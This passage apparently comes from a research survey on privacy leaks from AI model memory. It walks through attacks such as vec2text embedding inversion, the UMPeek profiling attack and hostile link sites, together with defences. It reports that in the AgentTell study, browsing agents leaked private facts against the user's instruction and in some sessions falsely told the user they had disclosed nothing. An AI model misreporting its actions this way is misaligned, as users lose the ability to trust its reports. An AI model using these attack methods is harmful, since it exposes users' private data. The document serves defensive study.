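| Model | Measure | User's messages | Key facts | One sentence per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | codes extracted | 73% | 29% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | questions answered | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | codes extracted | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | questions answered | 59% | 54% | 52% |

Storing key facts instead of the full history cut extraction by about 60% on both Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, according to the revised paper of July 2026. A workshop abstract by Chen and colleagues reported larger reductions, 76% for Gemma and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. Other papers still quote that range, but the revised figure is the better one to use.

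The loss of personalisation was small but not negligible. Gemma's score fell from 57% to 52%, a loss of about one correct answer in eleven. On a stricter score, which checked each fact in an answer separately, the loss was at most two points. But when the researchers compared three models on a subset of 100 histories, all three lost 11 or 12 points on the first measure.

Condensing the history also made leakage depend less on the number of items retrieved. When memory held the user's messages, retrieving six items instead of one helped Gemma answer more questions (46% to 66%), but it also raised extraction from 47% to 90%. When memory held key facts, extraction hardly changed on the first benchmark but rose from 20% to 34% on a second with longer histories, so retrieving fewer items can still protect users with long records.

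A summary either copies a random code exactly or loses it, but most private facts survive rewording. If a summary replaced "levothyroxine" with "medication for an underactive thyroid", this test would count the drug as protected, though a reader would learn more from the new wording. Chen and colleagues sorted the facts in the expected answers into those that needed exact wording and those that could be paraphrased. As Gemma's memory went from full messages to key facts to single sentences, its score on exact wording fell from 40% to 37% to 32%, while its score on facts that could be paraphrased stayed at about 44%. An attacker who asks the right question can learn whatever remains in the assistant's memory, and the researchers accept that exact matching can't detect reworded facts.

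The result is more relevant to passwords and account numbers, which resemble the planted codes. But a list of key facts still let through 29% of the codes on Gemma, probably because the program that wrote the list treated a "private session token" as a key fact.

Chen and colleagues also tested deletion, on 50 histories. When they deleted only the original message, the code was still recoverable from the summary in about 20% of cases, the same as before the deletion. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, dropping the summary, and masking the code in it each reduced this to zero. A provider that condenses histories therefore has to track which parts of a summary came from which message, or it can't fully carry out a user's deletion request.

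### What real memory entries contain

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 users. About 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Names appeared in 14.6%, jobs, employers or similar economic details in 5.8%, places in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%.

Some notes were not condensed at all. One contained a student's database username and password, and another contained an access token for an analytics service. GPT-5 classed 23 notes as medical records. Those that Garimella checked were fully specific, and one listed six drugs with their doses. Another 703 notes identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a spouse or a doctor, who had no say in this and no way of finding out.

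The notes reveal more together than separately. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at SAP and whose wife Maria is expecting their second child. Each fact is unremarkable, but someone with all three could probably find the person on LinkedIn. Of the 577 users with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. These ratings are only a model's estimates, and Garimella did not try to identify anyone.

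Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, compared what users told ChatGPT about their health with what it saved. They used 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users, almost certainly the four-country group that Zaman and Garimella studied, and 7,051 memory entries from 766 of these users. ChatGPT had saved about 95% of the entries unprompted, much as Dash and colleagues had found. An entry seems to combine all the notes from one conversation, which would explain why Garimella counted more.

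Llama-3.3-70B assigned each conversation and each entry to one of seven kinds of health information, or to none, and gave it a privacy risk score from 1 to 5. It labelled 21.31% of conversations and 41.11% of entries as containing health information. Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT's memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits and increases the risk of re-identification. The table breaks down both percentages using the paper's counts.

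| | Share of conversations | Share of memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or job, given as context for a health question | 8.4% | 25.6% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Symptoms | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Names of hospitals or doctors | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Patient numbers, living conditions | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Any of these | 21.3% | 41.1% |
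| Risk score above 1 | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Risk score of 4 or 5 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Most of the difference comes from notes about age, gender or job, and many of these may have had little to do with health. Llama gave at least 1,608 of the 2,899 "health" entries a risk score of 1, the score it was told to use for text with no personal health data. If only scores above 1 count, health information was slightly less common in the memory than in the conversations.

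The share of items with a high or extreme risk was the same for conversations and memory entries. A conversation contained six user messages on average, while an entry is usually one or a few sentences, so sensitive facts are more concentrated in the memory. In total, though, the conversations reveal far more, with about six high-risk conversations per user against one high-risk entry for every three users. An attacker who can copy everything would therefore gain more from the conversation log, but the memory would yield more if they could extract only a few lines.

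The scores are also a poor measure of re-identification, because they depend on the kind of information and ignore how many people share it. Naming a hospital scores 4 and mentioning depression scores 5, although depression is common. Before the scoring, software replaced names and places with placeholders, which removed some of the most identifying details. The instructions told Llama to assume any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so questions about a sick parent may have counted as disclosures. Nobody tried to link either source to a named person. A proper test would give the same attacker users' memories in one run and their full logs in another, then compare how many people it identified.

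The claim that passing symptoms become permanent traits rests on examples, such as a note that a user has a persistent dry cough. Symptoms made up a smaller share of the memory than of the conversations, so ChatGPT may have left most of them out. But any symptom it recorded could affect replies long after the user had recovered. The entries come from ChatGPT's older memory, whose notes could stay unchanged for months.

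### Keeping exact values apart from the notes

A profile could keep general facts in everyday use and restrict access to the exact ones. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) built such a memory, SP-Mem, in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*.

1. When the user writes something, a model extracts the facts and marks any private values, using a list of 37 types that includes names, diagnoses, incomes and addresses.
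2. The software replaces each marked value with a vaguer one. It swaps names for a fragment or an alias, keeps only the last four digits of phone and account numbers, and puts ages and sums of money into bands. A model generalises the rest.
3. The vaguer notes go into the memory that the assistant searches. The exact values go into a separate protected store, and a key links each note to its value.
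4. When a request arrives, a model decides whether the task needs private values. If it does, the assistant asks the user for permission and restores only those values. If the user refuses, the assistant works from the vaguer notes.

In the researchers' examples, "nurse" becomes "healthcare professional", a street address becomes its city and "2 children" becomes "has children". Ruth's notes would describe a healthcare professional in Tarnley who has children. Working hours aren't among the 37 types, so the assistant could still plan meals around her night shifts without asking her anything. To write to her landlord, it would have to ask her permission to use her name and address.

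Wang and colleagues tested SP-Mem on 100 synthetic users, each with 21 past conversations and 54 new requests. The software found 99.2% of the private values, and 96.5% of the values it marked were private. On requests that needed only the user's preferences, exact private values appeared in 0.33% of SP-Mem's replies, compared with 16.00% when the model received the whole history. When a task needed private values and the user refused permission, those values still appeared in just over 1% of replies. SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but depending on the model, it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of cases where it should have.

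GPT-4.1 then compared SP-Mem's replies with those of other systems. The paper reports how often SP-Mem won or tied, which makes it look stronger than a count of wins would. A comparison counted as a tie if GPT-4.1's choice changed when the two replies swapped places. On tasks where the assistant was free to use what it needed, SP-Mem won or tied against the full history on task completion 65% of the time with GPT-5.2-Chat and 45% with Qwen3-14B, so the full history won outright 35% and 55% of the time. SP-Mem did better on using the person's preferences, winning or tying 79% and 72% of the time. It also used less than a third as much text per request as the full history.

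The privacy figures cover only exact values, so the test would record no exposure if a reply mentioned a healthcare professional in Tarnley with a hormone problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that generalised traits may still identify someone. How much generalising helps depends on the detail. If one resident in 100 is a nurse and one in 25 works in healthcare (invented figures), replacing "nurse" with "healthcare professional" gives an observer four times as many candidates. Replacing Ruth's street with her town helps much more.

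The detection rate would probably be lower on real histories, because the invented users' private facts came from the same 37 types that the software looks for. Ruth's ward and her daily school run don't fit any of those types neatly. In RAT-Bench, the rewriting loop lost most of its advantage when its list of details was incomplete, and SP-Mem could have the same weakness.

SP-Mem doesn't protect Ruth from her provider, which holds both stores. It should reduce what an outsider can extract through the assistant, but the researchers didn't run an extraction attack against it. For example, a malicious tool might wait until the user gives permission and then collect the restored values.

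### Reconstructing a text from its vector

Memory systems that search by meaning store a vector, or list of numbers, for each item. Attackers can sometimes turn these vectors back into text, though developers often assume this is impossible. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) recounts that Song and Raghunathan recovered unordered sets of words from sentence vectors in 2020, and that an attack called GEIA generated whole sentences in 2023. Also in 2023, John Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which at its best exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words each).

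Vec2text works by guessing and checking:

1. The attacker runs millions of public texts through the embedding model, the one that turns text into vectors, and trains a second model to predict each text from its vector.
2. Given a stolen vector, this second model writes a first guess at the text.
3. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the result with the stolen vector. A third model receives the guess and the difference between the vectors, and writes a better guess.
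4. The third step repeats until the guess's vector stops getting closer to the stolen one.

Suppose the stolen vector came from Ruth's sentence "I started on levothyroxine a month ago and I can't sleep after nights". The first guess might be "I began thyroid medication last month and cannot sleep at night". The guess's vector would be close to the stolen one but not identical, and the third model would use the difference to help correct the wording.

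In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the attack on newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral and on an older open model. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered word for word, ignoring capitalisation.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (older) |
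|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions and requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General questions and requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general ones, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are lower than the original 92%, but the texts and settings were different, so the drop doesn't show that newer embedding models are safer. The health figure may also be too high for personal messages. Elaasar and Lopes picked those texts by keyword from a public collection, where many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". They didn't check how many of the texts a model could guess without the vector. Ruth's sentence is 70 characters long and less predictable, so the rate for general requests is perhaps a better guide.

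Texts that the attack didn't recover exactly were often close. Average similarity in meaning was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose. The researchers didn't count how many names, numbers or diagnoses the attack recovered, so this score doesn't show whether a close version would name Ruth's drug or a different one.

Short notes are probably easier to reconstruct than long messages, because an embedding model produces a vector of the same size for both. Elaasar and Lopes didn't vary the length enough to test this, but if it is true, condensing conversations into brief facts before embedding them could make the vectors more revealing.

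Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five professional graphics cards, after which the attacker could use it on any number of vectors from the same model. Later methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which works from a small number of leaked vectors, and Zero2Text, which needs no training and has a language model propose sentences to compare with the stolen vector. All the attacks it surveys require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. A provider that runs its own private embedding model is therefore harder to attack than a developer who uses a public service, where the attacker already has access to the model and needs only the vectors.

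Elaasar and Lopes recommend protecting and deleting vectors under the same rules as the text they came from. Chen and colleagues' simplest deletion method would break that rule because it erased the message but kept its old vector. Their test couldn't detect this because they only questioned the assistant and never tried to reconstruct text from the vectors.

### A vector for a whole person

Elaasar and Lopes recovered single texts from single vectors, but a user vector combines many texts. Kim and colleagues average the vectors for everything in the user's history. Other systems use a trained model to condense the history. One design described in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* turns 50 events into 16 vectors.

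An average is hard to reverse because many different histories have the same one. Someone with a single copy of Ruth's average vector couldn't work out her three messages from it. But someone with two copies, taken before and after she sent a new message, could isolate that message with simple arithmetic. If e is the average of n vectors and e′ is the average after one more, the new vector is

v = (n + 1) × e′ − n × e

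Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and Ruth's average was (0.2, 0.6) after three messages and (0.3, 0.5) after the fourth. The fourth message's vector is then 4 × (0.3, 0.5) − 3 × (0.2, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.2), which the attacker could put through vec2text. The provider could do this at any time, and so could a thief with two successive backups. Such a simple subtraction would not work if the system retrained a condensed vector, as the second kind does.

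Even if nobody can reconstruct the text, a user vector can reveal personal attributes. An attacker who has the vectors of some people whose gender or age is known can train a classifier on them and apply it to everyone else. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reports that researchers have studied this risk in several fields and found that user vectors in recommender systems, which suggest films or products, can leak private attributes. In one earlier study, researchers could infer people's gender from their ratings after learning from only a few labelled users. Researchers have since developed defences, including *RAID* (2025), which works while the recommender is training. Those vectors come from ratings and purchases, so the results don't show how often such inferences would succeed for assistants. A vector computed from conversations probably preserves at least some of the clues that let Llama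 infer the country of most ChatGPT users from their messages.

Someone can also link a person's records by comparing user vectors, without decoding them, just as Pham and colleagues linked chats by the similarity of their vectors. The search that Kim and colleagues use to find similar users could find a second account belonging to the same person.

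## Inferring a hidden profile from personalised replies

An attacker needs a copy of user vectors to subtract, classify or compare them, but someone who deals with Ruth's assistant may learn similar things without one. A profile is useful only if it changes what the assistant recommends or does, and the people the assistant deals with can see the result. If the assistant turns down every morning appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, a dentist's receptionist could guess that Ruth works nights, even though the assistant never mentioned her job.

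This kind of inference is older than language models. In 2011, *You Might Also Like*, by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, inferred people's private choices from the lists of related items that shops and review sites publish. The method started with a few known facts about a person, such as books they had reviewed. If another book then rose in the lists for several of those books at once, the person had probably added it too. On LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing books, the method produced either 58 guesses per user with 50% accuracy or 6 with 90% accuracy. Those lists pooled the choices of many customers, whereas an assistant's reply can depend on one person's profile, with no one else's choices to obscure it.

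A reply is evidence about a profile if it is more likely with that profile than with another:

evidence ratio = P(reply | request, profile A) / P(reply | request, profile B)

The observer learns nothing when the ratio is 1. But if the ratio were 1 for every reply and every pair of profiles, the assistant would not be personalising its replies.

### Why one reply is weak evidence

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* illustrates the problem with an example. An outsider asks someone's assistant to suggest a restaurant and doesn't mention diet. The assistant leaves out places that mainly serve meat and recommends vegetarian ones. This could be because the user is vegetarian, but it could also be because the area has good vegetarian restaurants or the model tends to suggest them to everyone.

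Asking for a restaurant again would not help much, because the good restaurants nearby could lead to the same answer. So the outsider asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Good local restaurants wouldn't explain a vegetarian menu, but a vegetarian user would explain both choices. A meat menu would be evidence that the user isn't vegetarian, but if the outsider had asked for meat, it would show nothing about the user.

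Suppose (the figures are invented) that one user in ten is vegetarian, and that the assistant makes a vegetarian choice 90% of the time for vegetarians and 30% of the time for everyone else. The evidence ratio is 3, so each vegetarian choice triples the odds that the user is vegetarian, which start at 1 to 9.

| Different tasks in which the assistant chose vegetarian food | Odds | Chance that the user is vegetarian |
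|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the tasks give independent evidence, so the outsider needs different tasks. Random variation in the replies would lower the ratio and slow the outsider down, but the outsider could make up for this by asking more questions, so adding noise is a limited remedy.

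### An attack made of ordinary requests

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* automates this reasoning in an attack called UMPeek. The attacker is someone the assistant normally deals with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. They start with no information about the user and have no access to the user's account or the assistant's memory. They may send only ordinary requests, so they can't ask what the assistant remembers, and they see only its replies and visible actions.

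1. The attacker lists the choices that a task leaves to the assistant, such as diet, price or time of day.
2. They send a request that leaves those choices open. Each choice the assistant makes suggests a claim about the user.
3. They repeat the task to see whether the choice recurs.
4. They pick another task for which the remaining explanations predict different choices, and continue for up to 16 follow-up requests.
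5. They keep a claim only if it rests on a visible choice and no comparable choice contradicts it. A claim that rests on one unexplained recommendation also needs support from a second reply.

The study used 16,323 tasks from four benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem-v2, everyday requests from PersonaLens, tasks in which the assistant uses tools from ETAPP, and questions about long conversations from LoCoMo. It ran every task with three memory systems, for 48,969 evaluations in total. Mem0 retrieves short notes, Graphiti keeps a graph of people, things and events, and LangMem with LangGraph gives the assistant a long-term store to search. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B wrote the replies.

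The attacker's claims were scored against a list of true facts using F1. If the list holds four facts and the attacker makes five claims, three of them right, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

UMPeek averaged 0.619, while the best earlier attack scored 0.100. One attack that reached 0.100 applies the method Staab and colleagues used to guess attributes from Reddit comments. ADAM, which maps an assistant's memory by adapting its requests, scored 0.002. The earlier attacks look for stored text or for clues in a person's own writing, and the assistant revealed neither, so the gap reflects the change of target more than the quality of those attacks.

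The table gives UMPeek's F1 in each setting.

| Memory system | PersonaMem-v2 | PersonaLens | ETAPP | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (retrieved notes) | 0.467 | 0.752 | 0.583 | 0.795 |
| Graphiti (graph) | 0.613 | 0.592 | 0.512 | 0.817 |
| LangMem with LangGraph (long-term store) | 0.607 | 0.742 | 0.523 | 0.800 |

No format was consistently the safest. Mem0 leaked least on two benchmarks and Graphiti on the other two, and the three systems' averages lie between 0.63 and 0.67. The attack infers the profile from the assistant's choices, so how the memory stores a fact makes little difference.

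Condensing a history, which made planted codes much harder to extract, therefore offers no such protection against an observer who wants the meaning rather than the wording. But it does limit what the observer can learn. If Ruth's profile records that she is a tenant but leaves out her address, no series of questions will reveal the address. The study didn't compare full and condensed histories for the same users, so we can't tell from it how much condensing helps here.

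Facts also leak only to the extent that they affect the assistant's choices. Ruth's night shifts would affect almost any reply about times, so an outsider could infer them quickly. Her thyroid condition would rarely affect a restaurant booking, though it might well affect what the assistant asks a pharmacist.

### What the follow-up questions add

On a balanced subset of 3,072 evaluations, the researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time.

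| Version of the attack | F1 |
|---|---|
| First reply only | 0.003 |
| First exchange, interpreted with the help of the public task description | 0.153 |
| Fixed list of follow-up requests | 0.281 |
| Chosen follow-ups, keeping every claim | 0.606 |
| Full attack | 0.651 |

The fixed list and the full attack both used about 15 follow-ups, so the difference comes from choosing each question based on the earlier answers. This comparison is more informative than the one with the older attacks. It also means that a business that asks every customer's assistant the same questions would learn much less than someone who set out to profile one person.

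Even the full attack had a precision of only 0.634 on this subset, so more than a third of its claims matched nothing on the list. The researchers also tested whether the claims could predict the assistant's choices in three further tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, UMPeek scored 0.289 across all the tests, compared with 0.147 for the best earlier attack. On PersonaMem-v2 it scored under 0.09 with every memory system. An outsider could learn a true fact about the user and still be unable to predict what the assistant would do next.

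The test's numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The users' preferences and conversations were largely synthetic, and because the benchmark was built to measure personalisation, it contains tasks in which the profile matters. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and the researchers set it to give its most likely answer each time, which makes its choices more consistent than a typical product's. A stronger model might use the profile more skilfully and reveal more, or might detect the pattern in the questions.

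The scoring is also crude. Software counted a claim as correct if it was in the right category and either matched the true fact directly or met a 72% threshold for word overlap. This rule can reject a good paraphrase, such as "avoids dairy" for "lactose intolerant", and accept a claim that shares most of its words with a fact but differs on the point that matters.

### Commercial memory services

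In August 2026 the researchers tried the attack on three commercial services for developers: Google's Vertex AI Memory Bank, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Memory and Mem0's hosted platform. They gave each service synthetic conversations and let it build its own memory, then checked which facts it had stored and picked 20 of them as targets. The attacker could send only three requests.

The UMPeek attack had an average F1 of 0.500, against 0.180 for the best older attack. It found half of the 60 true facts, one per target. An older attack, Imprompter, found 45% of them but made many more false claims, so its precision was only 0.113. With 20 targets per service, the results are imprecise, and on Google's service the margins of error for UMPeek and the other attacks overlap.

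In one exchange, the attacker asked an assistant using Mem0 for lesser-known places in Iceland. The reply centred on locations that suit photographers, and UMPeek inferred that the user liked travel photography. In another, on Amazon's service, the reply put an aquarium first and explained that calm, watery places help the user to concentrate. UMPeek accepts both hints and outright statements as evidence, so its scores combine the two.

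Choosing targets that the service had stored is a reasonable way to test whether stored facts leak, but it doesn't measure how much a service stores. In a further test, OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps working notes and turns some of them into long-term memory, had retained only 28 of the 206 facts checked. When one retained fact was tested from each of 25 agents, the first reply contained a matching choice in all 25 cases. The other 178 facts had apparently not reached the memory. An outsider who targeted a random OpenClaw user would therefore learn a much smaller share of what that user had told it than the 25 matches suggest.

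### Checking replies before the assistant sends them

A developer could screen each reply before the outsider sees it. UMPeek's developers tested two such checks from earlier work.

PrivacyChecker, introduced in *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), instructs the model to list each piece of information that a reply would pass on, with its source, its recipient, the person it concerns, its type and the conditions for sharing it. The model then leaves out any piece it judges inappropriate to share. In the developers' own test of 493 cases, Qwen3-14B disclosed something it shouldn't have in 37.5% of cases without the check and 15.9% with it. Its helpfulness fell from 2.65 to 2.49 on a scale from 0 to 3.

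In the second check, before answering, the model estimates what the questioner already knows and could work out with the answer. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, designed it for cases in which several agents each hold a harmless piece of information, such as a customer's name or a list of purchases, and a questioner combines them. In their tests, it blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive queries, but the success rate on harmless tasks was 53% to 62%, compared with about 65% to 76% with lighter checks.

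Both defences worked less well against UMPeek. After 16 follow-ups, the attacker still recovered about 65% as much with PrivacyChecker as with no defence, and about 90% as much with the second check. A list of vegetarian restaurants can reveal a user's diet without stating it, so PrivacyChecker has no statement to remove. A request for catering doesn't look like an attempt to learn something, so a model that considers the questioner's motives has little reason to refuse.

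The researchers therefore built a third defence that tracks how personalisation changes the assistant's choices. The software compares the assistant's personalised choice with the one it would make without the profile. It counts any difference as exposure and adds it to a running total for that outsider. Once the total passes a threshold, the software withholds the personalised behaviour.

The table shows how much the attacker recovered, followed by the assistant's score on its tasks. Each benchmark uses a different measure for the task scores, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

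| Benchmark | PrivacyChecker | Reasoning about the questioner | Comparison with an unpersonalised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | 0.324 / 0.664 | 0.445 / 0.682 | 0.260 / 0.482 |
| PersonaLens | 0.503 / 0.273 | 0.631 / 0.236 | 0.172 / 0.155 |
| ETAPP | 0.421 / 0.118 | 0.454 / 0.390 | 0.280 / 0.356 |
| LoCoMo | 0.034 / 0.095 | 0.247 / 0.404 | 0.037 / 0.288 |

The comparison lowered average recovery to 0.187. The 65% and 90% figures imply an undefended score of about 0.49 on this sample, so the attacker still achieved roughly 38% of that score. This defence greatly reduced the assistant's performance on PersonaMem-v2 and PersonaLens, where it produced the worst results. On ETAPP, however, it beat PrivacyChecker on both measures. PrivacyChecker had very low recovery on LoCoMo but also the lowest task score there, probably because the questions ask for personal facts and the check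 withheld them.

The running total contributed almost nothing. Removing it raised recovery on a smaller sample only from 0.179 to 0.190 and barely changed the task scores. Removing the comparison raised recovery to 0.242 and lowered the task scores on all four benchmarks, because the software then suppressed useful content unrelated to the profile.

Loosening the threshold improved the assistant's performance on all four benchmarks and raised the attacker's recovery of the hidden profile on three. None of the thresholds prevented recovery while keeping the assistant's performance at the level of an undefended one. A vegetarian suggestion helps a vegetarian user because it differs from the default, and an outsider can use the same difference to infer the user's diet. An assistant could avoid some of this leakage by personalising a choice only when the user would otherwise lose something, but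 the useful personalisation would still be visible to whoever receives the reply.

### Which assistants outsiders can question

An outsider can't send requests to a chatbot that answers only its owner, though they may see a few replies that the owner publishes or forwards. The provider could infer the profile from replies at any time, but it normally holds the profile already.

The risk starts when an assistant answers other people. The leaks that Jarin and colleagues found in Gemini's emails were facts written out in the text. A filter on outgoing text could catch many of those, but not a choice of restaurant. Other designs go further:

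- A scheduling assistant may remember a user's medical restriction and use it when proposing an appointment, an example from *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026).
- In *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for group chats, the assistant belongs to one member, and its instructions tell it to use that member's memories to personalise replies that the whole group can read.
- *PAC-BENCH* (2026) anticipates that every person and organisation will have an agent that communicates with other people and their agents. Another agent could send 17 requests in a few minutes, where a human caller might arouse suspicion or lose patience.

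In most of these settings the outsider knows whose assistant it is, so removing the user's name from the stored history would not help.

Negotiation is an especially clear case, because each offer reveals something about the negotiator's limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an agent that offers $2,600 for health insurance, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a budget of about $3,000. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, software that had learned from past offers estimated the budget to within 5% of the possible range 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle. Randomising the offers, most strongly in the early rounds, cut this to between 33% and 40%, but also reduced the share of successful deals from 97.0% to 90.4%. The software had learned only from offers without randomisation, so software trained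 on randomised offers would probably do better.

An agent that browses the web also exposes its choices to every site it visits. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents built on six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, read a private fact on one simulated website and then completed a task on another. The second site offered options that matched particular facts, such as registering for an event through a trade union, and a general option that worked equally well. The user had told each agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

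The agents still chose the option that matched the user's private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When they held a different fact, they chose that option only 1.2% of the time, so a general preference for it doesn't explain the result. In about a third of the sessions that leaked, the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing. For example, after opening the help page for the user's subscription plan, Claude said it "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open". The facts came from the same session, not from a stored memory, and the websites were simple replicas. But an agent with a long-term memory would carry many more facts from site to site.

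The instruction had some effect, as some agents cited it as their reason for choosing the general option. Agents rarely leaked the name of the user's bank or health provider, but they often leaked the user's occupation and subscription plan. They leaked a fact more often when the first task had required them to use it than when they had only come across it. Shahriar and colleagues recommend choosing the general option whenever it does the job equally well, which in their test would have left the user no worse off.

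A hostile site can arrange its links so that an agent's choices gradually reveal the user's interests and circumstances. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), such a site recovered facts about simulated users with an F1 of 0.80 when the agents followed its links. Four existing defences, which mostly look for planted instructions or outgoing private data, changed that score by at most 0.03. The researchers then had the software fetch the linked pages regardless of the user's interests, so that the agent could choose among local copies without revealing its choices to the site. This lowered F1 to 0.39 but required more than four times as many page fetches. The site's list of claims still contained 99% of the true facts, but nearly three-quarters of its entries were now false.

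## Keeping the history on the user's device, and adding noise

A provider that holds Ruth's profile can query it directly, no matter how it is disguised, while an outsider has to question her assistant to learn about her. Salemi and Zamani consider the provider's access effectively equivalent to revealing the original, so they keep the whole history on the user's device.

### How far a provider can question a profile

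The argument holds against any method that only stops people from reading the profile. Even if nobody can turn a list of numbers back into text, a model must still be able to use it to answer questions about Ruth, or it would be useless for personalisation.

But "effectively equivalent" goes too far, because no question can bring out details that the profile leaves out, such as Mr Petrie's name.

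In *DP-MemView*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the idea that a profile limited to one task is safe. They built 320 pairs of synthetic memories, with the two in each pair differing only in whether they contained evidence of a sensitive attribute, such as a health condition. An outside app asked the assistant 16 ordinary questions, half of them on subjects where the attribute mattered, and a classifier predicted from the replies which memory the assistant had. The researchers report the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random case with the attribute above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

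The AUC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.842 with the text of all the relevant records and 0.832 with only the records for that kind of task. Two other models also showed little difference. Limiting a profile to meal planning doesn't hide diabetes, because meal planning is where evidence of diabetes is most useful. It would hide facts that meal planning never needs, such as Ruth's address.

Encryption and random noise are two other ways around the argument. Encryption can stop the provider from reading the answers, and noise can limit how much any number of questions reveals.

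### How P3 divides the work

Salemi and Zamani's own system, P3, uses the provider's model for most of the writing but never sends it the history. It produces a reply in five steps:

1. Software on the device retrieves the ten items in the user's history that best match the question. It also notes any email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and similar details in them.
2. The device sends the provider only the question. The provider's large model drafts the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply.
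3. A small model on the device, which sees the question and the retrieved items, checks the drafted tokens in order. It accepts a token unless it considers another one more than 20 times as likely.
4. At the first token that fails, the device substitutes its own favourite and discards the rest of the draft.
5. The device sends the corrected text back, with the noted details masked, and the provider's model drafts the next ten tokens. The loop repeats until the reply is complete.

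If T is the drafted token and T* is the small model's favourite, the rule for accepting T is:

P(T) / P(T*) ≥ 0.05

Suppose Ruth asks when she should go running on Tuesdays, and the provider's model drafts "early in the morning". The small model on her device, which has access to her rota, gives "morning" a probability of 0.02 and "afternoon" 0.70 (the figures are invented). The ratio is 0.03, so the device changes the word to "afternoon". If "morning" had a probability of 0.10, the ratio would be 0.14 and the word would stay. The device therefore replaces a word only when the small model gives another word a much higher probability, and most of the wording still comes from the provider's model, which writes better.

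Salemi and Zamani tested P3 on 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a benchmark that lists what a good answer should cover for each user. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 1. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Set-up | Qwen 2.5 (3B on the device, 14B at the provider) | Gemma 3 (4B on the device, 12B at the provider) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the history | 0.395 | 0.535 |
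| Large model without the history | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P3 | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model with the history | 0.492 | 0.640 |

P3 reached between 90.3% and 95.7% of the quality of full personalisation (the last row), depending on the models and the subject. The large model already reached about 85% without any information about the user. With Qwen, P3 kept 56% of the improvement that the history brought to the large model, and with Gemma it kept 43%.

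The device wrote only 9.2% of the tokens, about 23 in an average reply of 253. A reply took 23.6 seconds, including 4.9 on the device. However, both models ran on data-centre graphics cards, and a phone would be slower. P3 also needs the provider's cooperation. The researchers couldn't use it with GPT or Gemini, whose public interfaces didn't let them resume a half-written reply.

A threshold of 0.05 for accepting tokens worked best among six values between 0 and 0.4. The paper's text and algorithm imply opposite effects of raising the threshold, so it is unclear which kind of error the other values caused.

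### What the corrections reveal

Salemi and Zamani used GPT-4.2 as the attacker on 200 examples to measure how much a provider could learn from a question and its finished reply. In the linkability test, the attacker had to pick the user's profile from five similar ones. In the inference test, it had to pick the right value of one attribute, such as occupation or religion, from five options.

| What the attacker sees | Right profile | Right attribute |
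|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 20% | 20% |
| The question | 22.5% | 55% |
| The question and P3's reply | 24% | 58.5% |

P3 therefore leaked 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more than sending the question alone, a difference of three to seven people out of 200. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so the true increase could be zero or several times as large.

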